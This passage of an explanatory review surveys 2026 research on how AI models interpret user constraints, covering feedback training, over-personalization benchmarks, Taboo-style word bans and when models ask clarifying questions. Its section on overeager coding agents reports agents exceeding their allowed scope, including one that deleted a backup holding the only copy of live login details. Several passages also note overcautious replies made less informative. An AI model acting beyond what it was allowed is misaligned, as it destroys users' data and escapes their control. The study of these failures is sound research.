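The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so the bracket is 0 and L_DPO is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised reply and halves that of the ordinary one, L_DPO falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. L_SFT rises if the model becomes less likely to give its old reply. L_DPO therefore encourages the model to change where the feedback applies, while the rest of the loss discourages change elsewhere.

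Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small model, with 100 pieces of feedback. The middle column of this table shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the maximum. The last column shows how much its behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, so lower is better.

| Method | Follows the feedback in scope | Changes elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
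| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on in-scope prompts only, with L_DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| Imitating the revised replies, plus old replies elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Stephan and colleagues summarise this as a 30% reduction in overgeneralization compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The change outside the scope fell from 0.503 to 0.150. That is a drop of 35 points, or 70%, so the 30% probably refers to points. They also call C3PO's adherence comparable to prompting, which seems generous, since adherence fell from 0.677 to 0.563.

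The last column counts change in either direction, so a birthday message that gained emojis would count as much as one that lost them. A score of 0.503 therefore doesn't mean that the model obeyed the feedback in half of the cases where it shouldn't have.

When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, the spread of feedback to prompts it didn't cover fell by roughly half, but the model also ignored feedback that did apply. The trained version avoided much of this trade-off, but it learned to draw the boundary where GPT-4 would. That is fairly safe for the email instruction, whose scope is explicit. With "keep it simple", training would build GPT-4's guess about the scope into the model, where the user couldn't easily see it.

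### Stored preferences in the wrong place

Many assistants now remember what users tell them in earlier conversations, so they can apply a preference to tasks the user wasn't thinking about when stating it. Researchers call the resulting mistakes over-personalization. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how personal information can make a reply feel unnecessary, distracting, sycophantic or intrusive.

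A user who likes jokes and wants the assistant to call him "Rambo" probably doesn't want jokes or the nickname in a letter to an insurance agent. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages, such as a loan application or a letter to the tax authorities, for users with five stored preferences each. Only some of those preferences, such as bold formatting, suited the message. One model opened the loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

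Yoon and colleagues repeated the test on four of the models, adding an instruction to use the preferences that fitted the task and leave out the others.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the instruction | Suitable, with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
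| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences. Mistral 7B, an older and much smaller model, applied only 38.5% of the unsuitable ones, a lower share than any of the four, but it also applied only 49.8% of the suitable ones. More reasoning did not help either, because it increased the use of both kinds in both model families that Yoon and colleagues compared with and without it.

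The added instruction worked surprisingly well, given how little it told the models. Gemini 3 Pro could evidently tell that jokes don't belong in a tax letter, and had been treating the stored preferences as commands. Lu and colleagues had less success with a similar instruction. It reduced the share of cases in which Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose the preference-based reply from 11.5% to 3.6%, but models that wrote their own replies kept using preferences in both situations. The results may differ because Yoon and colleagues kept only cases where the right answer was clear, and almost anyone can see that a letter to a court is formal. Setting aside the coffee preference takes more inference, because a model has to work out what a nearly empty wristband means for the order.

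### Agents that do more than the task allows

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup that held the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code deleted all five files.

In one benchmark of 500 scenarios, an action is overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. About 7,500 test runs covered four agent products and six models. Fixed rules check the record of each run for forbidden actions. The agent can always finish the task without taking any of them.

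Before building the full benchmark, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included text stating what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped when running each of three models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
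| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the agent overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios when the prompt stated the scope, and in 13 when it did not. An agent that is given the scope can compare each action with the text, so an overstepping rate of 0.0% shows only that it can follow stated limits. Testers may spell out the limits to make the grading fair, but the test then no longer measures whether the agent can work them out for itself.

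If the prompt doesn't state the limit, the testers need some other way to make sure there is one. Qu and colleagues listed the permitted actions where only the grading rules could use them. They also wrote scripts for a cautious, a moderate and a reckless agent, and kept a scenario only if the cautious script broke fewer rules than the reckless one. This ensures that cautious and reckless behavior score differently in each scenario, but it doesn't show that users would put the limit in the same place. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs, and the human verdict matched the rules on only 19 of the 25 runs the rules had flagged, with all the disagreements coming from a single type of scenario. The published rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

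The two columns also show different failures. An agent under-applies a constraint when it oversteps a scope the user has stated. If a developer says only "fix the bug" and the agent rewrites the deployment settings, the agent has instead failed to infer a limit that nobody mentioned. Agents rarely under-applied a stated constraint in these 76 scenarios.

Overstepping despite an explicit statement of scope was more common in the full benchmark, where such statements helped much less. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that didn't indicate the scope and 11.8% of those that stated it explicitly, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full benchmark also varied the style of the prompt, the number of files and other features, which may have hidden some of the effect. But the researchers had picked the 76 paired scenarios by hand, and one of the results above,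 the 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, was only 6.6% under a different random seed. Qu and colleagues treat the jump from 0.0% to 17.1% as an upper limit. Adding a sentence about scope is unlikely to prevent every overstep.

The choice of agent product mattered more than the statement of scope. Each product combines a model with software that instructs it and carries out its commands. All four products ran the same three models.

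| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands' habit of asking before it continues. Asking doesn't seem to have made OpenHands less useful, since it completed slightly more tasks than the other products. Its overstepping rates, however, leave out runs that timed out. The products also ran without the permission checks that can stop an action before it happens, so these figures don't measure how often a user with those checks on would lose a file.

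The ranking also depended on the kind of task. In a repeat of the benchmark, Claude Code overstepped in 45% of runs on the 20 configuration scenarios, Gemini CLI in 42%, and OpenHands in none. On the 25 clean-up scenarios, OpenHands overstepped in 20% of runs and Claude Code in 8%. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few scenarios of each kind, but they are a reason to doubt that a product which respects "don't touch the config" will be equally careful when a user asks it to tidy a folder.

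### Keeping to a word ban and still getting the idea across

A model could avoid every spoiler by writing a recap too vague to be useful. The party game Taboo makes this problem measurable, because a player has to describe a word without using certain related words, and the description succeeds only if someone else can guess the word. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small models play Taboo in Italian with 194 cards from the board game.

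Models avoided forbidden words fairly reliably when the prompt listed them. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, followed the rules in 91.2% of its descriptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed them in 97.4%, but in only 72.2% with its reasoning turned off. Without any list, the models would have followed the rules by chance in a quarter to a third of cases.

People guessed the right word from only 23.4% of the descriptions that models wrote under a ban stated in the prompt. When people described cards to each other, the guessers were right 85% of the time for written descriptions the describers had thought over and 95% for spontaneous ones. This comparison somewhat favors people, because they described different cards and could refine their spontaneous descriptions as the game went on. The models were also poor at describing things. While researchers were altering one model's internal signals,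 it wrote a description of semolina that was about a small hard bump on the skin.

Comparing the models' descriptions with and without the ban helps separate its effect from their general weakness. Candussio and colleagues also had Gemma guess the words, and checked whether the start of the right word was among its ten most likely guesses. For Gemma's own descriptions, the share that met this test fell from 24.7% without a ban to 11.3% with the list in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b's, it fell from 21.6% to 16.5% with reasoning, but rose slightly from 17.5% to 18.6% without reasoning. The ban clearly made Gemma's descriptions less informative, but the evidence for gpt-oss-20b is mixed.

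Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the forbidden words as the model wrote. People guessed 38.1% of these descriptions, compared with 23.4% when the model was only told to avoid the words. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model under instruction becomes overcautious and leaves out useful details, while a blocked model has to find another precise way to say what it means. If that is right, a vague recap loses much of its detail because of the model's caution, not the ban itself.

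One version of the blocking software applied the constraint too broadly. Before the model started writing, it banned every word fragment that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or with part of a forbidden phrase. One card forbade the exclamation *per la miseria*, which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", so the software banned 2,171 fragments, including common prepositions and the start of the word for "width". Another version avoided this by checking each word only after the model had finished it, and backtracking if the word was forbidden.

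The researchers deliberately left out of the prompt the rule that a Taboo player may not say the answer, which anyone who knows the game would take for granted. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning said the answer in 3.1% of its descriptions. When software blocked those words instead, it said the answer in 17.5%, compared with 12.9% when there was no ban. Perhaps the list in the prompt suggested Taboo and its other rules to the model. Software that only blocks the listed words can't provide that clue, and by removing the closest alternatives, it may push the model towards something the user never thought to forbid.

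### What a test of both errors would need

Several of these experiments score both kinds of error. Stephan and colleagues measured whether a model followed a piece of feedback within its scope and otherwise left its behaviour unchanged, and Yoon and colleagues counted suitable and unsuitable uses of preferences. PersistBench, a test of assistants with long-term memory, also covers both errors but uses separate samples for each. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), it has 200 samples in which memories from unrelated subjects could leak in, 200 in which memories could make the model too agreeable, and 100 in which using memories helps.

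The pairs that Lu and colleagues built come closest to testing both errors on the same constraint, because a model passes only if it handles two situations correctly under the same preference. Average accuracy across situations can hide a complete failure to draw the boundary, since a model that always applies a preference, or one that never does, will get half of the situations right but pass no pairs.

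But each of their preferences points to one overall choice, such as which coffee to buy. "No spoilers" applies to every sentence of a reply, and a recap can be helpful in one sentence and give away the plot in the next. A test of that constraint would need pairs of requests close to the boundary, one on each side. The reader at chapter 10 might ask for a recap of chapter 3, where the likely mistake is to withhold too much, and then ask whether the victim's sister matters, where the likely mistake is to reveal something. The prompt shouldn't explain what counts as a spoiler, or the test would have the problem that Qu and colleagues found.

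Testers could grade replies using the guessing procedure from Taboo. They could show the model's reply to people who had also stopped at chapter 10 and ask them who the murderer is. If these readers guessed better than similar readers who had not seen the reply, the reply revealed something, even if no single sentence mentioned a later event. The same people could say whether the reply answered the question. They should also mark where they would have drawn the line, and testers should record any disagreements, because grading against a single answer would penalise a model for drawing the line where half of its users would.

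Testers could tell an agent "don't touch the config" and give it two bugs, one that it can fix only after reading the config file and one that is quickest to fix by overriding a setting. Qu and colleagues already record overstepping and task completion, but they report them as separate averages. Testers could instead score them together on each pair of bugs, so that an agent fails if it leaves the first bug unfixed because it won't open the file, or if it fixes the second with an override script.

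## How models choose between asking and guessing

An agent that can't tell whether "don't touch the config" covers a start-up script could ask the developer. Most of the tests above scored a single reply or action, so a model had little to gain from asking. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) let models ask questions but penalized each one, and gave the models two speakers, one more trustworthy than the other.

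### A game with two speakers

In the game Build What I Mean, a model follows written instructions to place coloured blocks on a grid. One instruction calls for a stack of three green blocks and then adds, "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one." It leaves out the height of the yellow stack. The usual assumption is that a missing colour or number matches whatever the builder has just made, so the yellow stack would also have three blocks.

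Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which 12 are underspecified. Pragmatic Pia omits a detail only when the usual assumption supplies it correctly. Everything Literal Lisa states is accurate, but the usual assumption is right for only 4 of her 12 underspecified instructions. After each build, the model sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn that an inference that is safe with Pia often fails with Lisa.

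A correct build earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction for 5 points, and it gets a correct answer. If *p* is the probability that a guess is right, the two options are worth:

guess: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

ask: 10 − 5 = 5

Guessing earns 20*p* − 10 points on average, where *p* is the probability that the guess is right, and asking earns 5. Asking is therefore better when *p* is below 75%. With Pia, the usual assumption is always right, so each question wastes 5 points. With Lisa, it is right a third of the time, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average. Given these rates, a builder should question Lisa about all 12 gaps and Pia about none.

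The top three rows of this table show what simple strategies would score across both speakers' instructions if the builder never misplaced a block. The points for the three models follow from their average accuracy and number of questions.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct builds | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Asks about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
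| Never asks, always makes the usual assumption | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

All three models scored below a builder that never asked questions and always made the usual assumption. Gemini built more accurately than GPT-5.1 but ended with fewer points because it lost about 119 points per game by asking questions. It also asked about nearly every missing detail, so a lack of information can't explain most of its wrong builds. GPT-5.1's accuracy was below the 80% it could have reached without asking questions, so it either misplaced blocks or didn't make the usual assumption when it should have.

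The models distinguished between the speakers in a separate experiment without questions, where they rated their certainty after each build on a scale from 1 to 4. When an instruction was incomplete, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. Their ratings for complete instructions hardly changed with the speaker. Yet GPT-5.1, whose ratings differed most between the speakers, never asked Lisa a question in the experiment that allowed it.

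One reason may be that the models misdiagnosed the problem. When Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the speakers, they said that Lisa left out more information, though both speakers left out the same amount. That explanation gives a model no reason to treat a gap in Pia's instructions differently from one in Lisa's. Gemini also kept asking Pia questions even though nearly all her answers confirmed what it would have assumed. The price of questions probably mattered too, since models asked about almost every incomplete instruction in a pilot where questions were free.

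People distinguished somewhat more between the two speakers. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the participants asked no questions. The other 40 asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, an average of 7.4 questions for Lisa and 5.5 for Pia. That is a wider gap than Claude's 9.5 and 8.5. But these people received no answers and faced no penalty for asking beyond the effort of typing, so their questions were closer to expressions of doubt. The comparison shows that people's doubts depended on the speaker, but not that they would have played the game better.

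All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The game's rules also specify how many points are at stake. If a wrong build lost 40 points instead of 10, asking would be the better choice whenever a guess was less than 90% likely to be right. Users don't specify the stakes, so a model told "no spoilers" has to estimate how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

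### Estimating what an answer would be worth

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have the model make this comparison explicitly. Their method, REVOIR, requires no extra training. Before each reply, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and weights each one by how well it fits the conversation.
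2. The model drafts a reply and scores it against every description. The weighted average is the value of replying now.
3. It drafts several questions. For each question, it simulates the answers that users with different intentions would give, adjusts the weights, and scores the reply it could then write.
4. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and answering it.
5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than replying now, and otherwise replies.

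Most earlier methods assumed that the conversation ends with the reply. REVOIR also allows for a user who corrects the assistant afterwards, so it compares:

value of asking = average value of the reply after an answer − cost of the question and answer

value of acting = value of the reply now + expected value of a second attempt − cost of the correction

As with expected regret, a question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the assistant does.

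One test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the answers. With GPT-5.4-mini, two variants that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In the other test, a simulated household robot prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The best previous method, which required training, satisfied 44% of these preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% for unfamiliar users and asked about a fifth as many questions.

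REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. That lead seems to come from the profiles of other users in its prompt. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, roughly the same as always asking, but asked an eleventh as many questions.

When simulated users could correct a reply, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. Relying on corrections suits a constraint like "keep it simple", since a user who finds an explanation too technical can ask for a simpler one. But a correction comes too late once a reply has revealed a spoiler. In the question-answering test, the penalties depended only on message length, so a developer who wanted REVOIR to respect "no spoilers" would have to add a penalty for the harm a wrong reply does.

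Giving an ordinary model more time to reason did not have the same effect. As Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, the model asked fewer questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of to check whether it had understood the request.

REVOIR works only if the agent first considers the relevant possibilities. If it never considers that an auditor might have approved the exact config file, none of its simulated developers will mention the audit, and the agent will see no value in asking about it. The agent also looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users.

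### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small separate model, the clarifier, to decide when an agent should ask. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier reads the conversation and the action's result, then either writes a question or indicates that none is needed.

During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, *G*. They reward the clarifier according to how much the question and answer help a language model predict a written description of that goal:

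reward = [log P(G | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G | conversation)] / L

Here *L* is the length of the description in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. Staying silent earns 0, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative reward. By step 200 of training, the average reward was about 0.15, meaning the exchange made each token of the goal roughly 16% more probable on average. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could have earned its reward by asking a vague "Can you tell me more?"

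Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 conversations with a shop's customer service, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five different agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell to 23.0%. In another test, as the researchers let a clarifier ask more questions, success improved up to a point and then levelled off or fell, apparently because the extra exchanges cluttered the conversation.

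Better questions may not have been able to add much more than this gain of 3.7 points. With the agent Qwen3-8B, the clarifier raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%. When the researchers instead gave that agent the user's full intent at the start, it succeeded on 18% of tasks, so most of its remaining failures came from how it carried out the tasks. The test was also small, since each airline task counts for two percentage points.

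Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to information gain as a guide because a question can be informative without being useful. Suppose a reader at chapter 10 asks for a recap of chapter 3 and adds "no spoilers". Asking whether that includes spoilers for the film version would reduce the model's uncertainty about the constraint, but it wouldn't change the recap. REVOIR would therefore assign the question no value, although a clarifier trained to predict the reader's whole intention could earn a reward for asking it.

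### Charging for questions during training

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, use reinforcement learning to teach a model to ask questions. The model tries different actions and learns from the rewards. In their task, a customer in a shop asks about "that jacket" when several jackets are in view. The model can name the jacket it thinks the customer means or ask about something like its brand, price or position. It gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. It can ask up to three questions and loses 0.1 points for each. By the same calculation as in the block game, a question that would identify the jacket is worth asking whenever a guess is less than 95% likely to be right.

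In their method, BACE, a language model writes one possible question and one possible answer at every turn. A small add-on, the chooser, predicts the total reward that each would lead to and picks the better one. To prepare the chooser, the researchers replay the same situations, answering at once in one run and asking first in the other, and train it on the outcomes. Reinforcement learning then improves the predictions by changing only the chooser, so it can't make the questions worse.

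Without training or instructions for the task, the language model asked a question in about half of the cases where there was nothing to clarify, and failed to ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. Many of its questions were offers to put something in the customer's basket. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it would have received by never asking.

BACE scored 0.940, only slightly more than the 0.938 scored by a model trained to imitate an ideal questioner. BACE's main advantage is that its chooser learns from outcomes, while imitation requires someone to work out the right move at every step. The other reinforcement learning methods did worse than imitation. In one run of GRPO, a widely used method, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training and finished at 0.881.

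The task is also much easier than interpreting a constraint, because the model receives a list of the objects the customer could mean. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that over 99% of BACE's decisions followed a single rule, to ask while more than one candidate remained. A programmer could have written that rule by hand. A model that reads "no spoilers" has no list of possible scopes, and it would pester the user if it asked until only one was left.

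### Why models learn not to ask

Much of a chatbot's training rewards individual replies. For example, a rater might compare two replies to a request for a recap without spoilers. One is a decent recap, and the other asks, "How far have you read?" The question may lead to a better recap, but only in a later reply that the rater never sees. If the rater prefers the first reply because it is useful straight away, the model learns to guess. Khebour and Krishnaswamy suggest this as a possible reason why language models check their understanding less often than people do.

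Deng and colleagues' results show that judging questions in isolation doesn't solve the problem. When they replaced their reward with another model's rating of each question, the clarifier did as well on shop tasks but much worse on airline tasks, where the agent's success rate fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without any questions.

Zhang, Knox and Choi tried to correct this in 2025 by simulating the next turns of the conversation. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user interprets an ambiguous request differently, and training favours the question whose answers best help the model recover each user's interpretation.

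M R and colleagues extend this to conversations with several questions. They start from very detailed descriptions of photographs, break each description into details, and hide up to 15 of them. A language model turns the remaining details into a short request. The assistant reads the request and questions a simulated user, who knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes a new description, and its reward is the share of hidden details that this description contains. The assistant has 32 conversations for each request, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in those that scored above the group's average.

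When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, the share of details it recovered rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% afterwards. When it could ask nothing, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards, so it had become better at asking but not at guessing.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered questions until they chose to stop.

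| Average per round | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, and their images improved more. But they also read and wrote more words, so counting questions alone would overstate how much effort the training saved them.

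The assistant learned what to ask better than it learned when to stop. During training it had a fixed number of questions and no penalty for asking them, so it had no incentive to weigh another question against the user's time. When M R and colleagues let it decide when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training it with simulated users who lost patience didn't clearly help, even when it was tested with other impatient users.

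### Anthropic's written intentions for Claude

Developers can also tell a model in writing how to interpret people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude models to have. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for especially serious cases. That approach suits user constraints fairly well, since no set of rules could anticipate every use of "keep it simple". But Claude, like Fuller's judge, still has to work out what a rule is for before applying it.

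Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. The results from Build What I Mean don't test whether it does, because Claude Opus 4.5 came out two months before Anthropic published the document.

### When to ask first

Asking first makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo and the user already knows the answer. Requests often need clarification. In a large set of conversations where users requested database queries from human experts, 31.9% of the conversations included at least one request that needed it, according to *PleaSQLarify*. Asking may also keep agents from overstepping, since the coding product that habitually asked before continuing did so least in Qu and colleagues' benchmark.

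But users leave things out for different reasons, and asking a question doesn't help in every case. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) distinguishes the four reasons in this table. The other columns show how each applies to constraints.

| Why the user left it out | Example | What a question would achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They have something definite in mind | The developer means every settings file | It gets the answer |
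| They will only know when they see it | The reader can't say whether a faint hint would bother them | The reader guesses, and may guess wrong |
| They trust the model to decide | A beginner says "keep it simple" | It hands back a decision the beginner wanted to avoid |
| They don't care | The developer has no view on where the agent puts its notes | It wastes their time |

A model that asks about every gap treats all four cases like the top row. Gemini did much the same in the block game when it questioned Pia. A question can also reveal what the constraint was meant to hide. For example, asking whether the reader minds hearing who dies in chapter 14 reveals that someone dies. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight may return to find that it stopped at the first question.

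### When to act and state the assumption

A model can instead choose the most likely scope, act on it and tell the user what it assumed. It might end a recap with "I've covered chapters 1 to 10 only." The user can read this in a few seconds and reply only if the assumption is wrong. REVOIR's results with user corrections give this approach some support, although its replies didn't have to state their assumptions. Stating the assumption should make corrections even easier, because the user doesn't have to work out what went wrong.

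Stating an assumption while acting on it works poorly when the first attempt does the damage. If an agent runs a start-up script and then reports, "I assumed the ban didn't cover the start-up script," the developer finds out too late. The agent could state the assumption beforehand and wait for a reply, but that amounts to asking. The statement may also reveal too much, as when "I've left out what the sister does later" lets the reader know that she does something later.

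Users also have to recognise that the assumption matters. A developer who reads "I took the config to mean settings.yaml" may approve it without remembering that the project has a second settings file.

### When users should be more precise

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend argue that beyond a certain level of precision, users should stop describing what they want in ordinary language. They compare the length of a description in ordinary language with its length in a formal language, such as a programming language or musical notation. A formal description specifies every detail of the result, including those the user doesn't care about. Ordinary language can leave details out, but it is inefficient for specialised content because it also has to cover every other subject.

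They measure everything in bits. Let σ be the amount of information about the result that the task really requires, and *H* the amount needed to specify the result completely. *R* is the formal language's own redundancy, and Δ is the extra length that comes from using a general-purpose language. Then:

ordinary language needs at least σ + Δ

the formal language needs H + R

ordinary language can be shorter only if σ < H + R − Δ

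Suppose *H* is 100 bits, *R* is 10 and Δ is 30. The formal description then takes 110 bits, and the threshold is 80. A loose task that requires 50 bits could take as few as 80 in ordinary language, while a strict one that requires 90 would take at least 120. In an extreme case, a user would need about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, to pick out one particular 250-by-250-pixel image from all possible ones.

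A constraint could be expressed formally, as a setting instead of a sentence. The developer could make the config read-only, and a reading app could hide everything after chapter 10 from the model. Either would be more reliable than a model's interpretation of a four-word instruction. But the read-only setting would also block a harmless correction to a comment, and it wouldn't stop a script from overriding the file. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining natural and formal language, with formal controls for the parts that must be exact.

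Their theorem accounts only for the length of the description. They accept that formal languages take effort to learn, and that people often discover what they want by seeing attempts. The more serious objection is that users don't know what to be precise about. In M R and colleagues' study, people could look at the photograph throughout and typically wrote 74 words about it, yet good questions still brought out details they had missed. The reader at chapter 10 hasn't seen the rest of the book, and so is even less able to tell which details matter.

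### Showing users the possible readings

An interface can display several interpretations at once so that users don't have to think of them. *PleaSQLarify* does this for database requests. A language model writes about 50 versions of the query, and the software groups those that produce similar results and shows the groups on a map. It then offers a feature that only some versions have, choosing the one that would best narrow the options. The user accepts or rejects it, and this repeats until one version is left.

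In a study of twelve people who knew the database language, four said they hadn't realised a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. The researchers had supplied the requests. One was for films "lasting two hours", and one participant didn't wonder whether that meant exactly two hours or longer until they were exploring the alternatives. Five people found a version they liked better than the one they had intended. Stating an assumption would be most likely to fail these users, because they would have seen a single reading that looked fine.

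The same study also found drawbacks for users. One participant felt that they were "validating more, rather than being in control". Seven of the twelve participants could not find their original interpretation in at least one of the five tasks, though they could settle on another that satisfied them. Several felt limited to the versions offered, and one repeatedly wanted to see every column of a table when hardly any version included them all.

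A coding agent could adapt the idea by listing the files and actions it thinks "don't touch the config" covers and letting the developer tick or untick each one. For "no spoilers", a model would have to offer broad choices, such as "nothing after chapter 10" or "anything except the ending", because a list of specific spoilers would give them away. The developer with an approved file would still have to notice that correcting comments was missing from the agent's list.
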